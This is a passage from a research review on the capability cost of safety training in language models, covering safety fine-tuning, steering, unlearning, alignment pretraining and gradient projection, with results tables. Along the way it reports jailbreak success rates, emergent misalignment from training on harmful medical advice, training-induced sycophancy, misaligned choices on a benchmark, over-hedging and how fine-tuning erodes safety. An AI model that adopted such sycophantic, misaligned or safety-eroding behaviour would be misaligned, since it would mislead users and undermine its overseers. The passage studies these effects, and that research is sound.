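| LIMO-32B | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 |

For s1.1-32B, Huang and colleagues also ran two mathematics tests, AIME24 and MATH500. Average accuracy over the three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. The Qwen model had scored 40.8% before reasoning training, so DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by more than that training had raised it.

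The SafeChain and DirectRefusal datasets could lie on the same curve for this model. It lost 0.24 points of accuracy for each point of safety gained with SafeChain and 0.52 with DirectRefusal, but DirectRefusal also produced twice the gain, and the loss per point tends to rise with the gain. If the total loss grew with the square of the gain, a curve through SafeChain's result would predict a loss of 28.7 points at DirectRefusal's gain, close to the actual 30.9. Huang and colleagues report only one dose of each dataset, which isn't enough to tell whether the two share a curve.

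SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA accuracy by 8 points and didn't reduce its harmful answers at all. The loss can't be the result of a safer disposition, because the model didn't become safer. Similarly, when asked for a Spanish swear word beginning with "f", the original s1.1-32B found one after long reasoning. The SafeChain version didn't refuse either, but it wrongly concluded that there was no such word.

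The smaller losses are uncertain because the tests are short. AIME24 has 30 problems, and three of them account for nearly half of SafeChain's average loss on s1.1-32B. The GPQA scores are consistent with a test of 198 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. The DirectRefusal losses, at 15 to 23 points on GPQA and 43 on MATH500, are much too large to be sampling error.

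Short reasoning in the training examples is an obvious possible cause of those losses. A model trained for five passes on a thousand examples with the same six-word thought may start thinking briefly about everything, including mathematics problems that need pages of work. It might still be able to reason at length but no longer tend to do so, in which case the losses would reflect a change in disposition, though not the one the developers wanted.

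However, short reasoning can't explain all of the lost accuracy, because SafeChain teaches long reasoning and still reduced accuracy in all three models, although by only two questions in the DeepSeek model. Short reasoning may not be harmful in itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning ability.

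Huang and colleagues did not run a control that separates the effect of short thinking from the effect of refusing. One could train the same models on harmless questions, with an equally short thought and a normal answer. If accuracy fell just as far, refusal would explain little of the drop. One could also make the DirectRefusal models think for longer on the mathematics problems and see whether their scores recover.

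Huang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that safety data does less harm when it resembles the model's own output. SafeChain's reasoning came from a larger DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model in the table lost only 1 point on GPQA. But that model also gained less safety than the other model that improved with SafeChain, so its small loss may just reflect a small change.

### RL's Razor

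Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and say their results may not hold for reinforcement learning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes to avoid the safety tax by adding reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. This may help because Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning damages a model's other abilities much less than supervised training that teaches the new task equally well.

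"RL's Razor" trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions or tool use. For each task, it trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. It plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its average score on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, and drew a frontier showing the best tradeoffs each method achieved.

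The unrelated scores stayed nearly flat as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised training. The drop was steepest when the new skill was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. A robot-control model showed the same pattern when it learned to pick up a can and then had to open and close drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far training moves the model from its original outputs. They claim that the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets on other tasks. A developer could measure this divergence during training without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

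Reinforcement learning tends to produce a smaller divergence than supervised training because it is on-policy, meaning the model trains on responses it has just written. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a plain style with probability 0.3, correctly in a formal style with probability 0.1, and wrongly with probability 0.6. On-policy training rewards both correct styles. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the styles in proportion, the probability of the plain style rises to 0.75 and that of the formal style to 0.25. Supervised training on a teacher's answers, all in the formal style, raises the probability of the formal style to 1. Both models now always answer correctly, but the divergence of the new model from the old one is 0.92 after on-policy training and 2.30 after supervised training.

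The on-policy result is the smallest divergence possible for a model that is always right. If $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the new one,

$$\min_{q\ \text{always correct}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = -\log p(\text{correct})$$

which is −log 0.4 in the example. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, converges to this closest solution under conditions that real neural networks don't strictly meet. The theorem also measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting.

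Their most controlled test used a very small network. They first trained it to label images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits only, to say whether each was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so there were many equally correct ways to answer. They measured forgetting as the fall in accuracy on clothing.

Across about 500 runs per method, all the results fell close to a single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence. A quadratic fit to KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58% for the size of the change in the weights and at most 55% for the change in activations. In the language models, the KL fit explained only 71%, which the researchers attribute to noisy measurements.

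Because the network was small, they could also calculate the correct labels closest to the original model's own predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When they trained a network on the outputs of one already trained with reinforcement learning, both networks showed the same trade-off. The training algorithm therefore mattered only because it affected which answers the network learned to give.

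A further experiment on the chemistry questions ruled out another research group's explanation, that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting because it penalizes wrong answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, it forgot as little as it did with full reinforcement learning. A method that penalized wrong answers but used text from other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised training.

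Two fine-tuning methods can reach the same gain at very different costs because one moves the model further than it needed to. A steep cost curve from supervised training on text the model didn't write is therefore weak evidence of entanglement. DirectRefusal fits this explanation, since a reasoning model would almost never think in one fixed line on its own, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure how far the fine-tuned model diverged from the original.

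All the new tasks in these experiments were skills, and the law may not hold for dispositions. By the formula above, making a model always show a disposition that it already shows 40% of the time requires a divergence of at least 0.92. If the model shows it only 1% of the time, the minimum is 4.6. If the law does hold for dispositions, instilling rare ones would therefore cause more capability loss, whatever capabilities they involve. To look for entanglement, a researcher could compare the capability loss from changing a disposition with the loss from other training that moves the model equally far. Only a greater loss from changing the disposition would point to a specific link between it and the capability.

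KL divergence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. Ouyang and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty did not restore reading comprehension, while mixing in pretraining text helped much more with little loss of reward. A KL penalty limits the divergence directly, so the pretraining text probably worked by continuing to train the model on its old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues compared only methods that train on the new task alone. They also say they don't know why a larger divergence on one task should damage others, or whether the law holds for the largest models. Their supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off.

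### Alignment pretraining

Developers can also shape a disposition before fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the training text about AI systems. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act well.

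Their test has 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. In one, a model designing its successor must choose whether to make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Before any post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents 9%, on questions that covered the same scenarios as the documents. On 1,503 other questions, with no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%, so the model had not just memorized the right choices.

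Both models then went through identical post-training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%, a gain of 25 points. The benchmark scores, also from the models after post-training, give the capability cost:

| Benchmark | Ordinary model | Documents throughout | Documents in last 9% | Documents in last 1% |
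|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PopQA (facts) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CUTE (spelling) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

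Tice and colleagues describe an average loss of 2 to 4 points as minimal, but scores on some benchmarks fell further. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing scores 0.50. The ordinary model scored 16 points above that, and the model that saw the documents throughout lost 11 of those points. The researchers call MMLU scores "largely consistent", although both models that saw the documents late lost 6 points.

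It isn't clear that the documents' message caused any of these losses. The researchers could afford only one training run per version, and runs differ somewhat by chance. The version with documents throughout was also trained on its data in a different order. The ordinary training text came from a collection that its makers had tuned for several of these benchmarks, so adding almost anything else might have lowered the scores. The main benchmark comparison leaves out a good control, the model that Tice and colleagues trained on the same amount of text about misbehaving AI systems. If that model's scores fell as much, the losses would come from adding synthetic text rather than from the disposition.

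Adding the documents late in training gave a better trade-off between alignment and capability. The post-trained models chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when the documents were included throughout training and 15.2% when they were included only in the last 1%. Adding them late cut the average capability loss by more than half and used only about a tenth as much synthetic text.

This intervention changes the model's dispositions by giving it information. The documents describe what AI systems do, and a model trained to predict that AI assistants behave well also behaves well when told that it is one. Removing most of the text about AI from the training data had a smaller effect, lowering the misaligned share from 45% to 31%. Adding descriptions of good behavior apparently helped more than removing descriptions of bad behavior.

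### When a new skill brings a bad disposition

Training for a capability can also unintentionally change a disposition. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, reports two experiments on this reverse problem from a spring 2025 research program. The graphs plot performance on the trained task against alignment on other questions, so the side effect now appears on the disposition axis.

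In one experiment, the small model Gemma-2b-it was trained to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer that was always correct and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at this task and at a related kind of arithmetic that wasn't in the examples. It also became more sycophantic, and confirmed users' wrong claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine even when it gave the right answer to a direct question.

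The training examples never showed a user making a mistake, so "check the answer" and "always agree" fitted them equally well. The resulting graph is therefore not enough to show that mathematical skill and sycophancy are entangled. Including some users who were wrong would have distinguished the two behaviors. The researchers tested this indirectly by adding examples in which the assistant corrected wrong claims. Corrections about divisors reduced sycophancy about divisors, while corrections about capital cities had little effect on it.

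The other experiment trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, to see whether the bad behavior would stay within medicine. It spread to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers had about 300 examples of good behavior to prevent this. Adding them to the training data helped only when they were given more weight, and the model then learned the medical task less well.

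The two best trade-offs came from training on pairs of good and bad responses and from a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original answers on those same 300 prompts. In the sycophancy experiment, the KL penalty was again promising, as were keeping the model's activations close to the original and removing the part of each update that conflicted with the alignment data. But the confidence intervals in that experiment are wide, even with six training runs per method. The "task" in the medical experiment is also a disposition, so that trade-off is between two dispositions and isn't a capability cost.

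A toy experiment by the same group shows how a narrow update can look like general damage. They trained a model to name one of three colors for each combination of a word and a point, with 100% accuracy. They then trained it on new colors for words about positive emotions, such as "happy". Accuracy on every other category of words, including animals and foods, dropped to zero. Random guessing would have been right about a third of the time, so the model had probably applied the new rule to everything. When they added a few examples from other categories to the training data, the old answers began to return, even for some categories the examples didn't cover.

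### Style, length and format

A model can learn anything that its training examples have in common. The divisor examples had agreement in common as well as arithmetic, and the DirectRefusal examples have a fixed thought in common as well as refusal. Most fine-tuning data also has a typical length, tone and layout. A fine-tuned model may score lower because it has picked up these habits, and the loss would appear on a cost curve as part of the cost of the target disposition.

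The same habits can inflate the behavioral gain. Ouyang and colleagues found that the model they had trained only on sample responses was the least toxic. Human raters also judged its text the worst continuation of the prompt. The researchers say it may have been writing very short or broken responses, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to be offensive. InstructGPT also hedged too much on simple questions, probably because its raters had instructions to reward humility.

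Shenfeld and colleagues face this problem too. Their supervised mathematics data came from DeepSeek R1 and their science data from GPT-4o, so the model had to learn another model's style along with the skill. They acknowledge that benchmark scores can reflect format mismatches as well as real losses. As a check, they compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training, where 1 means no change. The supervised model's representations had clearly changed more, but that doesn't establish that it had lost knowledge, especially since changes in activations predicted forgetting poorly in their small network.

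A style control would help separate the loss caused by the target disposition from the loss caused by the style of the training data. The researcher trains a second copy of the model on examples with the same length, tone and layout but without the target disposition. Suppose the refusal data lowers GPQA accuracy by 15 points and the control data lowers it by 12. If the effects add up, refusal accounts for 3 of the 15 points.

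The researcher can also have the model write its own training examples and keep only those that show the desired disposition. The model then trains on text mostly in its own style, so training mainly changes how often it shows the disposition. The version of reinforcement learning without penalties did this on the chemistry questions, so part of the advantage that *RL's Razor* reports may come from not having to learn a new style. But the filter can still favor a style. If a model's firm answers happen to be shorter than its sycophantic ones, keeping the firm answers will also teach it to be brief.

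## How far better methods lower the cost

If two interventions produce the same behavioral gain in the same model and one of them loses less capability, the extra loss from the other was avoidable. For interventions $i$ and $j$ in the same class, with $B(j) \ge B(i)$ and $C(j) < C(i)$,

$$\text{crudeness of } i \;\ge\; C(i) - C(j)$$

because the intrinsic cost of that gain can't be higher than $C(j)$. Some of $C(j)$ may be crudeness too. The comparison fails if the gains differ much, since a method that changes the behavior less will usually look cheaper.

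### Steering for less time, or with a cleaner vector

Steering normally adds the vector at every token the model generates. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested Prefix Steering, which adds it at just the last token of the prompt or at a few more. They used four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The target behaviors were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem.

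For refusal in OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short prefix kept most of the increase in refusal from full steering and lost less accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Steering for longer added a little more refusal but lost more accuracy. The other models and tasks mostly showed the same pattern. In some cases full steering reached levels of control that the short versions didn't, so the two can't be compared at those levels.

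The effect of a brief push can last because the model's output becomes part of its input. Once it has written "Sorry", it tends to continue with a refusal. This can't fully explain the formatting tasks, where the behavior appears only after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect persists in the model's internal state or only through the words it has already written.

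Zhu and Zhu also prove that, for a single attention head, adding some steering vector to one existing token has exactly the same effect on the head's output as adding a prompt token. The proof holds the other activations fixed and assumes a mild condition on the head's weights. The vector depends on the input, and one vector may not work for every head at once, so this is far from a proof that steering can do whatever prompting can.

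In practice, prompting often does much less damage than steering. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviors and also prompted it to adopt them. A language model graded the replies from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 or 82.4 with prompting, depending on which of two models was prompted.

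Steering and prompting produced similar gains for only some of the behaviors. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits and prompting scored 87.9. On misaligned behaviors such as deception, they scored 71.3 and 69.4. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4 to prompting's 89.1, so it had both the smaller gain and the larger loss of coherence. But the coherence averages cover all the trials, including some with steering coefficients so high that coherence approached zero. The coherence gap of almost 39 points therefore probably overstates the damage at a sensible steering strength. Better vectors also helped, since using more examples to build the vector for a vegan persona allowed stronger steering before the model's output collapsed.

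Another option is to steer during training. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper on controlling character traits, builds a vector for a trait and can subtract it while the model runs to suppress the trait if fine-tuning has introduced it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can instead add the vector during fine-tuning. Suppose fitting the new data would push the activations 2 units towards sycophancy. If the vector already supplies those 2 units, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the shift disappears when the developer removes the vector.

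The two procedures would have the same effect in a perfectly linear model, but in a real one, subtracting the vector at every token disturbs the activations whenever anyone uses the model. Steering during training avoids this. A matched test would compare the two on the same capability tests, at equal levels of the trait and of the skill learned from the fine-tuning data. Even then, it would measure only the capability lost by preventing a new disposition, which may be less than the capability lost by removing an old one.

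The cleanest matched comparison for steering measures a loss of safety, not of capability. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The steering vectors made jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests, succeed more often. Their method, CAST, searches for the one direction whose removal from the steering vector best restores refusals of harmful requests. The removal must leave the vector's intended effect nearly unchanged and must not make the model start refusing harmless requests.

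| Model | Attacks that succeed: not steered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | CAST | Intended effect kept by CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

For corrigibility in Llama, the original vector raised the behavior score by 1.68 on a ten-point scale and the attack success rate by 18.35 points. The corrected vector raised the behavior score by 1.75 and the attack success rate by only 1.57 points, so nearly all of the increase in attack success was avoidable without a smaller change in behavior. Earlier work had found a direction in the activations that controls refusal, and removing it from the steering vector was the obvious remedy. This barely helped in Qwen2.5-7B, as the fourth column shows, and a researcher who had stopped there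 might have called the behaviors entangled with safety. Li and Kasneci chose the three behaviors that were easiest to steer, so others may be harder to separate from safety.

### Keeping training updates away from other abilities

Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each along the gradient $g$ of the training loss. A step that improves safety may also raise the model's error on, say, factual questions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, remove the part of each step that does this. They compute one gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples of truthful ones. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unit vectors at right angles that span these two gradients, the model moves along

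$$\tilde g = g - \langle g, u_1\rangle u_1 - \langle g, u_2\rangle u_2$$

A very small step along $\tilde g$ improves safety and leaves both reference losses unchanged. The projection removes the linear part of the cost curve, but the part that comes from curvature remains and grows with the size of the step. The gradients also rotate as the weights change, so Sun and colleagues recompute them every few steps. When they computed them only once, accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was 1.50%, no better than without projection (1.57%). Recomputing them every five steps raised it to 3.35%, the level of the untouched model.

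Their main experiment trained two models to refuse harmful requests, first on sample responses and then on pairs of better and worse ones. Simple averages of their four safety tests and six general tests give the following changes in points:

| Model | Gain: ordinary training | Gain: with projection | Cost: ordinary training | Cost: with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 32.0 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
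| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.0 | 17.3 | 6.3 | 1.4 |

The projection avoided about 63% of the capability loss in Qwen and 77% in Llama, with almost the same gain. However, models with the same averages can behave differently. In Llama, the projection lowered the refusal rate on toxic requests from real conversations from 59.4% to 45.8%, and raised it on requests involving stereotypes from 72.6% to 88.1%. In Qwen, most of the recovered capability was on an instruction-following test, while the loss on MMLU grew from 1.4 points to 2.9.

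Sun and colleagues summarize the results differently, by the average gain over all ten tests, which rises from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen. This figure averages relative changes, so it is very sensitive to tests with low scores. SimpleQA accuracy rose from 0.53% to 3.03%, which accounts for about 7.5 points of the 8.8-point increase in the average.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the model's activations instead of its losses. They run general text through the model and collect the inputs to a weight matrix $W$ as the columns of a matrix $K$. If a change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

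$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

and the layer responds to all those inputs exactly as before. Their method, NSPO, forces every safety update to meet this condition. It uses the principle behind single-fact edits, that a change along one input leaves inputs at right angles to it alone. With enough varied text, the inputs would span every direction and leave no room for an update, so NSPO ignores the directions in which they hardly vary. The protection is therefore approximate, and it doesn't extend to kinds of text missing from $K$.

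Niu and colleagues report that their method makes models safer than existing methods do on seven safety benchmarks, with almost no loss on seven general ones. The safety test was fairly easy for one of their two models, Llama 3 8B. Before any extra training, it complied with fewer than 8% of the harmful requests on six of the seven safety benchmarks, so there was little unsafe behavior to remove.

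A low-rank adapter limits the update more simply. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models on DirectRefusal, the data that sharply lowered accuracy in the *Safety Tax* experiments. As in those experiments, training all the weights made the models safer but worse at reasoning. A rank-1 adapter made them about as safe and kept their mathematics, science and programming scores close to the original, with slight drops in a few cases. Both versions were trained on the same one-line thoughts, so those thoughts alone can't be enough to destroy a model's reasoning.

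Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation is that refusal needs a change in very few directions, while full training of the 14-billion-parameter model changed the weights in most layers along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. In their simplified linear model, the damage grows with the number of unneeded directions and shrinks with the number of dimensions that the old ability uses. This predicts that LoRA will protect reasoning well and simpler abilities poorly. LoRA did stop helping when they trained a model that had learned only to follow instructions.

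The results from Sun and colleagues fit that prediction. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LoRA gained 33.5 points of safety, about as much as full training, but lost 14.1 points of general ability, compared with 5.1 for full training. However, they took LoRA's learning rate from a standard recipe, and it was a hundred times the rate for full training, so the larger loss may just be due to that rate being too high.

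### Unlearning without conflicting updates

In unlearning, one gradient lowers the forget loss and another lowers the retain loss, and the two often point in opposing directions. The usual method adds them. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this with two alternatives that prioritize the retain gradient.

Suppose a model has two weights, the forget gradient is (3, −2) and the retain gradient is (−1, −1). The first alternative, PCGrad, removes the part of the forget gradient that opposes the retain gradient, leaving (2.5, −2.5). It then adds the retain gradient to get (1.5, −3.5). To first order, this step does not harm retention, but its first component still has the opposite sign to the retain gradient's. SAGO, the paper's own method, compares the signs of the two gradients for each weight, using the forget gradient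 where they agree and the retain gradient where they disagree, so the step is (−1, −2).

They tested the methods by removing knowledge of dangerous biology, as measured by WMDP, from a model with 7 billion parameters. They first adjusted the settings to make the amount of forgetting as similar as possible, then compared accuracy on MMLU. The table shows the fall in each score, in points, for three forget losses:

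| Forget loss | Sum: gain | Sum: cost | PCGrad: gain | PCGrad: cost | SAGO: gain | SAGO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 39.7 | 34.7 | 39.9 | 6.8 | 38.4 | 5.7 |
| NPO | 33.9 | 21.6 | 31.5 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 3.8 |
| SimNPO | 38.3 | 33.1 | 35.7 | 3.4 | 36.2 | 2.4 |

With NPO, SAGO removed slightly more of the dangerous knowledge than simply summing the gradients did, and it lost 17.8 fewer points on MMLU. At least 17.8 points of the original loss therefore came from how the method combined its gradients.

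Knowledge close to the target was much harder to protect. When Xiao and colleagues made Llama 3 8B forget 50 famous people, scores on related subjects fell from 85.1 to 44.9 with SimNPO and a simple sum. With SAGO they fell to 56.9, still a loss of 28 points, but the model also forgot slightly less about the 50 people.

### When a lower cost is misleading

A new method can look impressive because the old one was poor. With SimNPO and a simple sum, the model scored 26.7% on MMLU, which is close to guessing. SAGO scored 30.7 points higher, but that lead is over a model that had nearly collapsed. RMU, a method from 2024, removed as much dangerous biology as SAGO and still scored 50.1%, so SAGO's lead over it is only 7.3 points. The 30.7-point lead does measure how crude the simple sum was, but few people would have mistaken that method's cost for the intrinsic cost.

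Coarse tuning can weaken a baseline too. Zhu and Zhu chose among four steering strengths, each ten times the one before. If the best strength for full steering lay between two of them, their results would understate how well full steering can work. They chose the strength for short prefixes from the same four values, so it isn't clear which method the coarse tuning hurt more.

The opposite problem arises when researchers tune a new method on the tests they report. Sun and colleagues tried recomputing the reference gradients every 2, 5 and 10 steps, and reported the scores for their preferred interval in their main table. Xue and Mirzasoleiman plotted the scores of every checkpoint, ten for LoRA and five for full training, so LoRA had more chances of a lucky score. LoRA's advantage held across three models and several tests, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

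Some of the loss that projection appears to prevent may have shifted to abilities that nobody tested. Projection protects the abilities that the reference examples represent. When Sun and colleagues used only the examples of helpful answers, SimpleQA accuracy was 1.94%, compared with 3.17% when they used only the truthful ones. An ability that neither set represents, such as translation, could decline without affecting any score in the paper. Testing abilities very different from those in the reference data would be the most informative check.

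Finally, a method that preserves more of a model's other capabilities may change the target behavior less deeply. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested refusals of direct requests and deliberately left out jailbreaks, so a rank-1 adapter might match full training on their tests and still be easier to jailbreak. Xiao and colleagues don't report any attempt to recover the forgotten biology. In tests by Di Gennaro and colleagues, rounding the weights brought back much of the text that SimNPO had seemed to remove. Sun and colleagues did test jailbreaks, and projection made their models more resistant. An automated jailbreak succeeded against 32% of requests after ordinary training on sample responses and 26% with projection. After training on pairs of responses, it succeeded against 54% without projection and 24% with it.

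### Are the improvements getting smaller?

If most of a cost comes from crude methods, it should fall quickly as methods improve and then level off near the intrinsic cost. The biology results seem to show this pattern. With SimNPO, PCGrad reduced the drop in MMLU score from 33.1 points to 3.4, and SAGO reduced it to 2.4, only one point lower.

Newer methods lose less at nearly the same level of forgetting. The loss was 9.7 points with RMU from 2024, 6.3 with RMU and a 2025 addition called BLUR, and 2.4 with SAGO in 2026. The second improvement was slightly larger than the first. For knowledge related to the 50 famous people, PCGrad reduced the loss by 15.3 points compared with the simple sum with NPO, and SAGO reduced it by another 13.3, so the gains show little sign of leveling off.

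Three data points are too few to show how low better methods can bring the loss, and a loss of 2.4 points can't fall much further anyway. Some of that loss may be appropriate, because MMLU includes questions on virology and other biology that a model without the dangerous knowledge might reasonably get wrong.

Xiao and colleagues didn't set out to measure a floor on the cost. That would require holding the model, the behavioral gain and a broad set of capability tests fixed, then recording the lowest known cost as new methods appear. The methods would have to be of different kinds, not all variants of gradient projection. Even if the lowest known cost stopped falling for a long time, that would be indirect evidence of a floor, so some researchers look for evidence in the model's internals instead.

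## Evidence that some cost is intrinsic to the model

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions specific to safety in the weights of five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, but didn't find any. Such directions would let a developer change a model's safety behavior without affecting anything else. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, they conclude that safety is "highly entangled with the general learning components of the model".

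### The search for a safety subspace

Their candidate directions come from the difference between two versions of a model. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights $W_0$ from the weights $W_A$ of the aligned version that the developer released. A singular value decomposition then splits the difference into directions and ranks them by how much of the change each one accounts for. The top $k$ directions, which form the columns of a matrix $U_k$, span the candidate safety subspace. For any later weight change $\Delta$,

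$$\Delta_{\text{inside}} = U_k U_k^\top \Delta, \qquad \Delta_{\text{outside}} = \Delta - \Delta_{\text{inside}}$$

Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, so Ponkshe and colleagues built a second set of candidates from base models they had trained only on safe responses.

They then fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers, and added back only the part of each update inside the subspace. They tested mathematics on GSM8K and had a language model grade replies to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. If the subspace were specific to safety, the part inside it should produce much of the harm from the harmful data but little of the gain in mathematics.

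As controls, they used the same number of directions, taken either at random from the full decomposition or from a random matrix. The size of the retained update depended only on the number of directions, whichever set they used, so neither the harmful nor the mathematical update was concentrated in the alignment directions. The effect on behavior did differ. The table, calculated from their scores, shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remained when they kept a quarter of the directions:

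| Model | Mathematics: alignment directions | Mathematics: random matrix | Harm: alignment directions | Harm: random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues say that the top directions amplify helpful and harmful behavior equally. This is true of the two smallest models, where the alignment directions roughly doubled both effects, but in the three larger models the directions amplified harm much more than mathematics. The mathematics figures are rough, because fine-tuning raised Qwen-2.5 7B's score by only 7 points and the published scores are rounded to the nearest point. Still, the pattern in the larger models looks more like partial separation than complete entanglement.

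In a test closer to a real accident, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% harmful data and 80% mathematics, then removed the part of the update that lay inside the alignment subspace. They hoped to reduce harmfulness and keep mathematical performance, but both fell together as they removed more directions. Removing alignment directions reduced mathematical performance faster than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness no faster. This finding rests on the paper's graphs, because the tables for this test are labeled as the earlier test and show scores rising where the text describes a fall.

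They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap, on a scale from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 1 for identical ones. The overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was never the largest, though it should have been if they shared a safety subspace, since the two kinds of training push safety in opposite directions. In the aligned models, the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematical one. This may be partly because those two updates start from the same model and use the same training settings, while the alignment update comes from the developer's own, very different training.

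### Other ways to separate safety

The experiments rule out one method of finding safety directions. The decomposition ranks directions by how much the weights changed, which may have little to do with how much each direction matters for safety. A small change that controls refusal could rank below a large change that controls the layout of an answer. The projection methods that protected general ability in earlier experiments chose their directions from gradients or from activations on general text, so their success doesn't conflict with this method's failure.

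The second set of candidates was meant to isolate safety, but the training behind it lowered Llama-2 7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's alignment lowered it to 1.74. A subspace derived from such a small change may miss most of what makes the released model safe.

Ponkshe and colleagues compared the activations from 5,000 mathematics prompts with those from two sets of harmful prompts of the same size. The two harmful sets didn't always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics set. But a single direction barely affects this measure, however important it is. If the activations from two sets of prompts each span 100 directions and share 99 of them, their overlap is 0.99, even if the remaining direction determines which requests the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along such a direction can control refusal in a given model, and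 deny only that the direction belongs to a stable subspace that encodes safety alone and survives further training.

Their results also provide little evidence about capability costs in the sense used here, because the mathematics score measures a newly learned skill. To check whether the projections damaged general ability, they tested two Qwen models on MMLU. Harmfulness changed, but MMLU accuracy stayed at about 61–62% in one model and 64–65% in the other at every setting, including after training on the contaminated data.

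A 2024 pruning and low-rank study by Wei and colleagues is evidence against an intrinsic capability cost, since removing a small, specific set of weights destroyed safety while preserving general capabilities.

### When capability training damages safety

Developers often see the same coupling in reverse when they fine-tune a model for a new skill and it becomes less safe. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* why this happens even when the training data is harmless.

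They start from the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly the model's predictions on safe responses react to small changes in the weights. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the loss of safety is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

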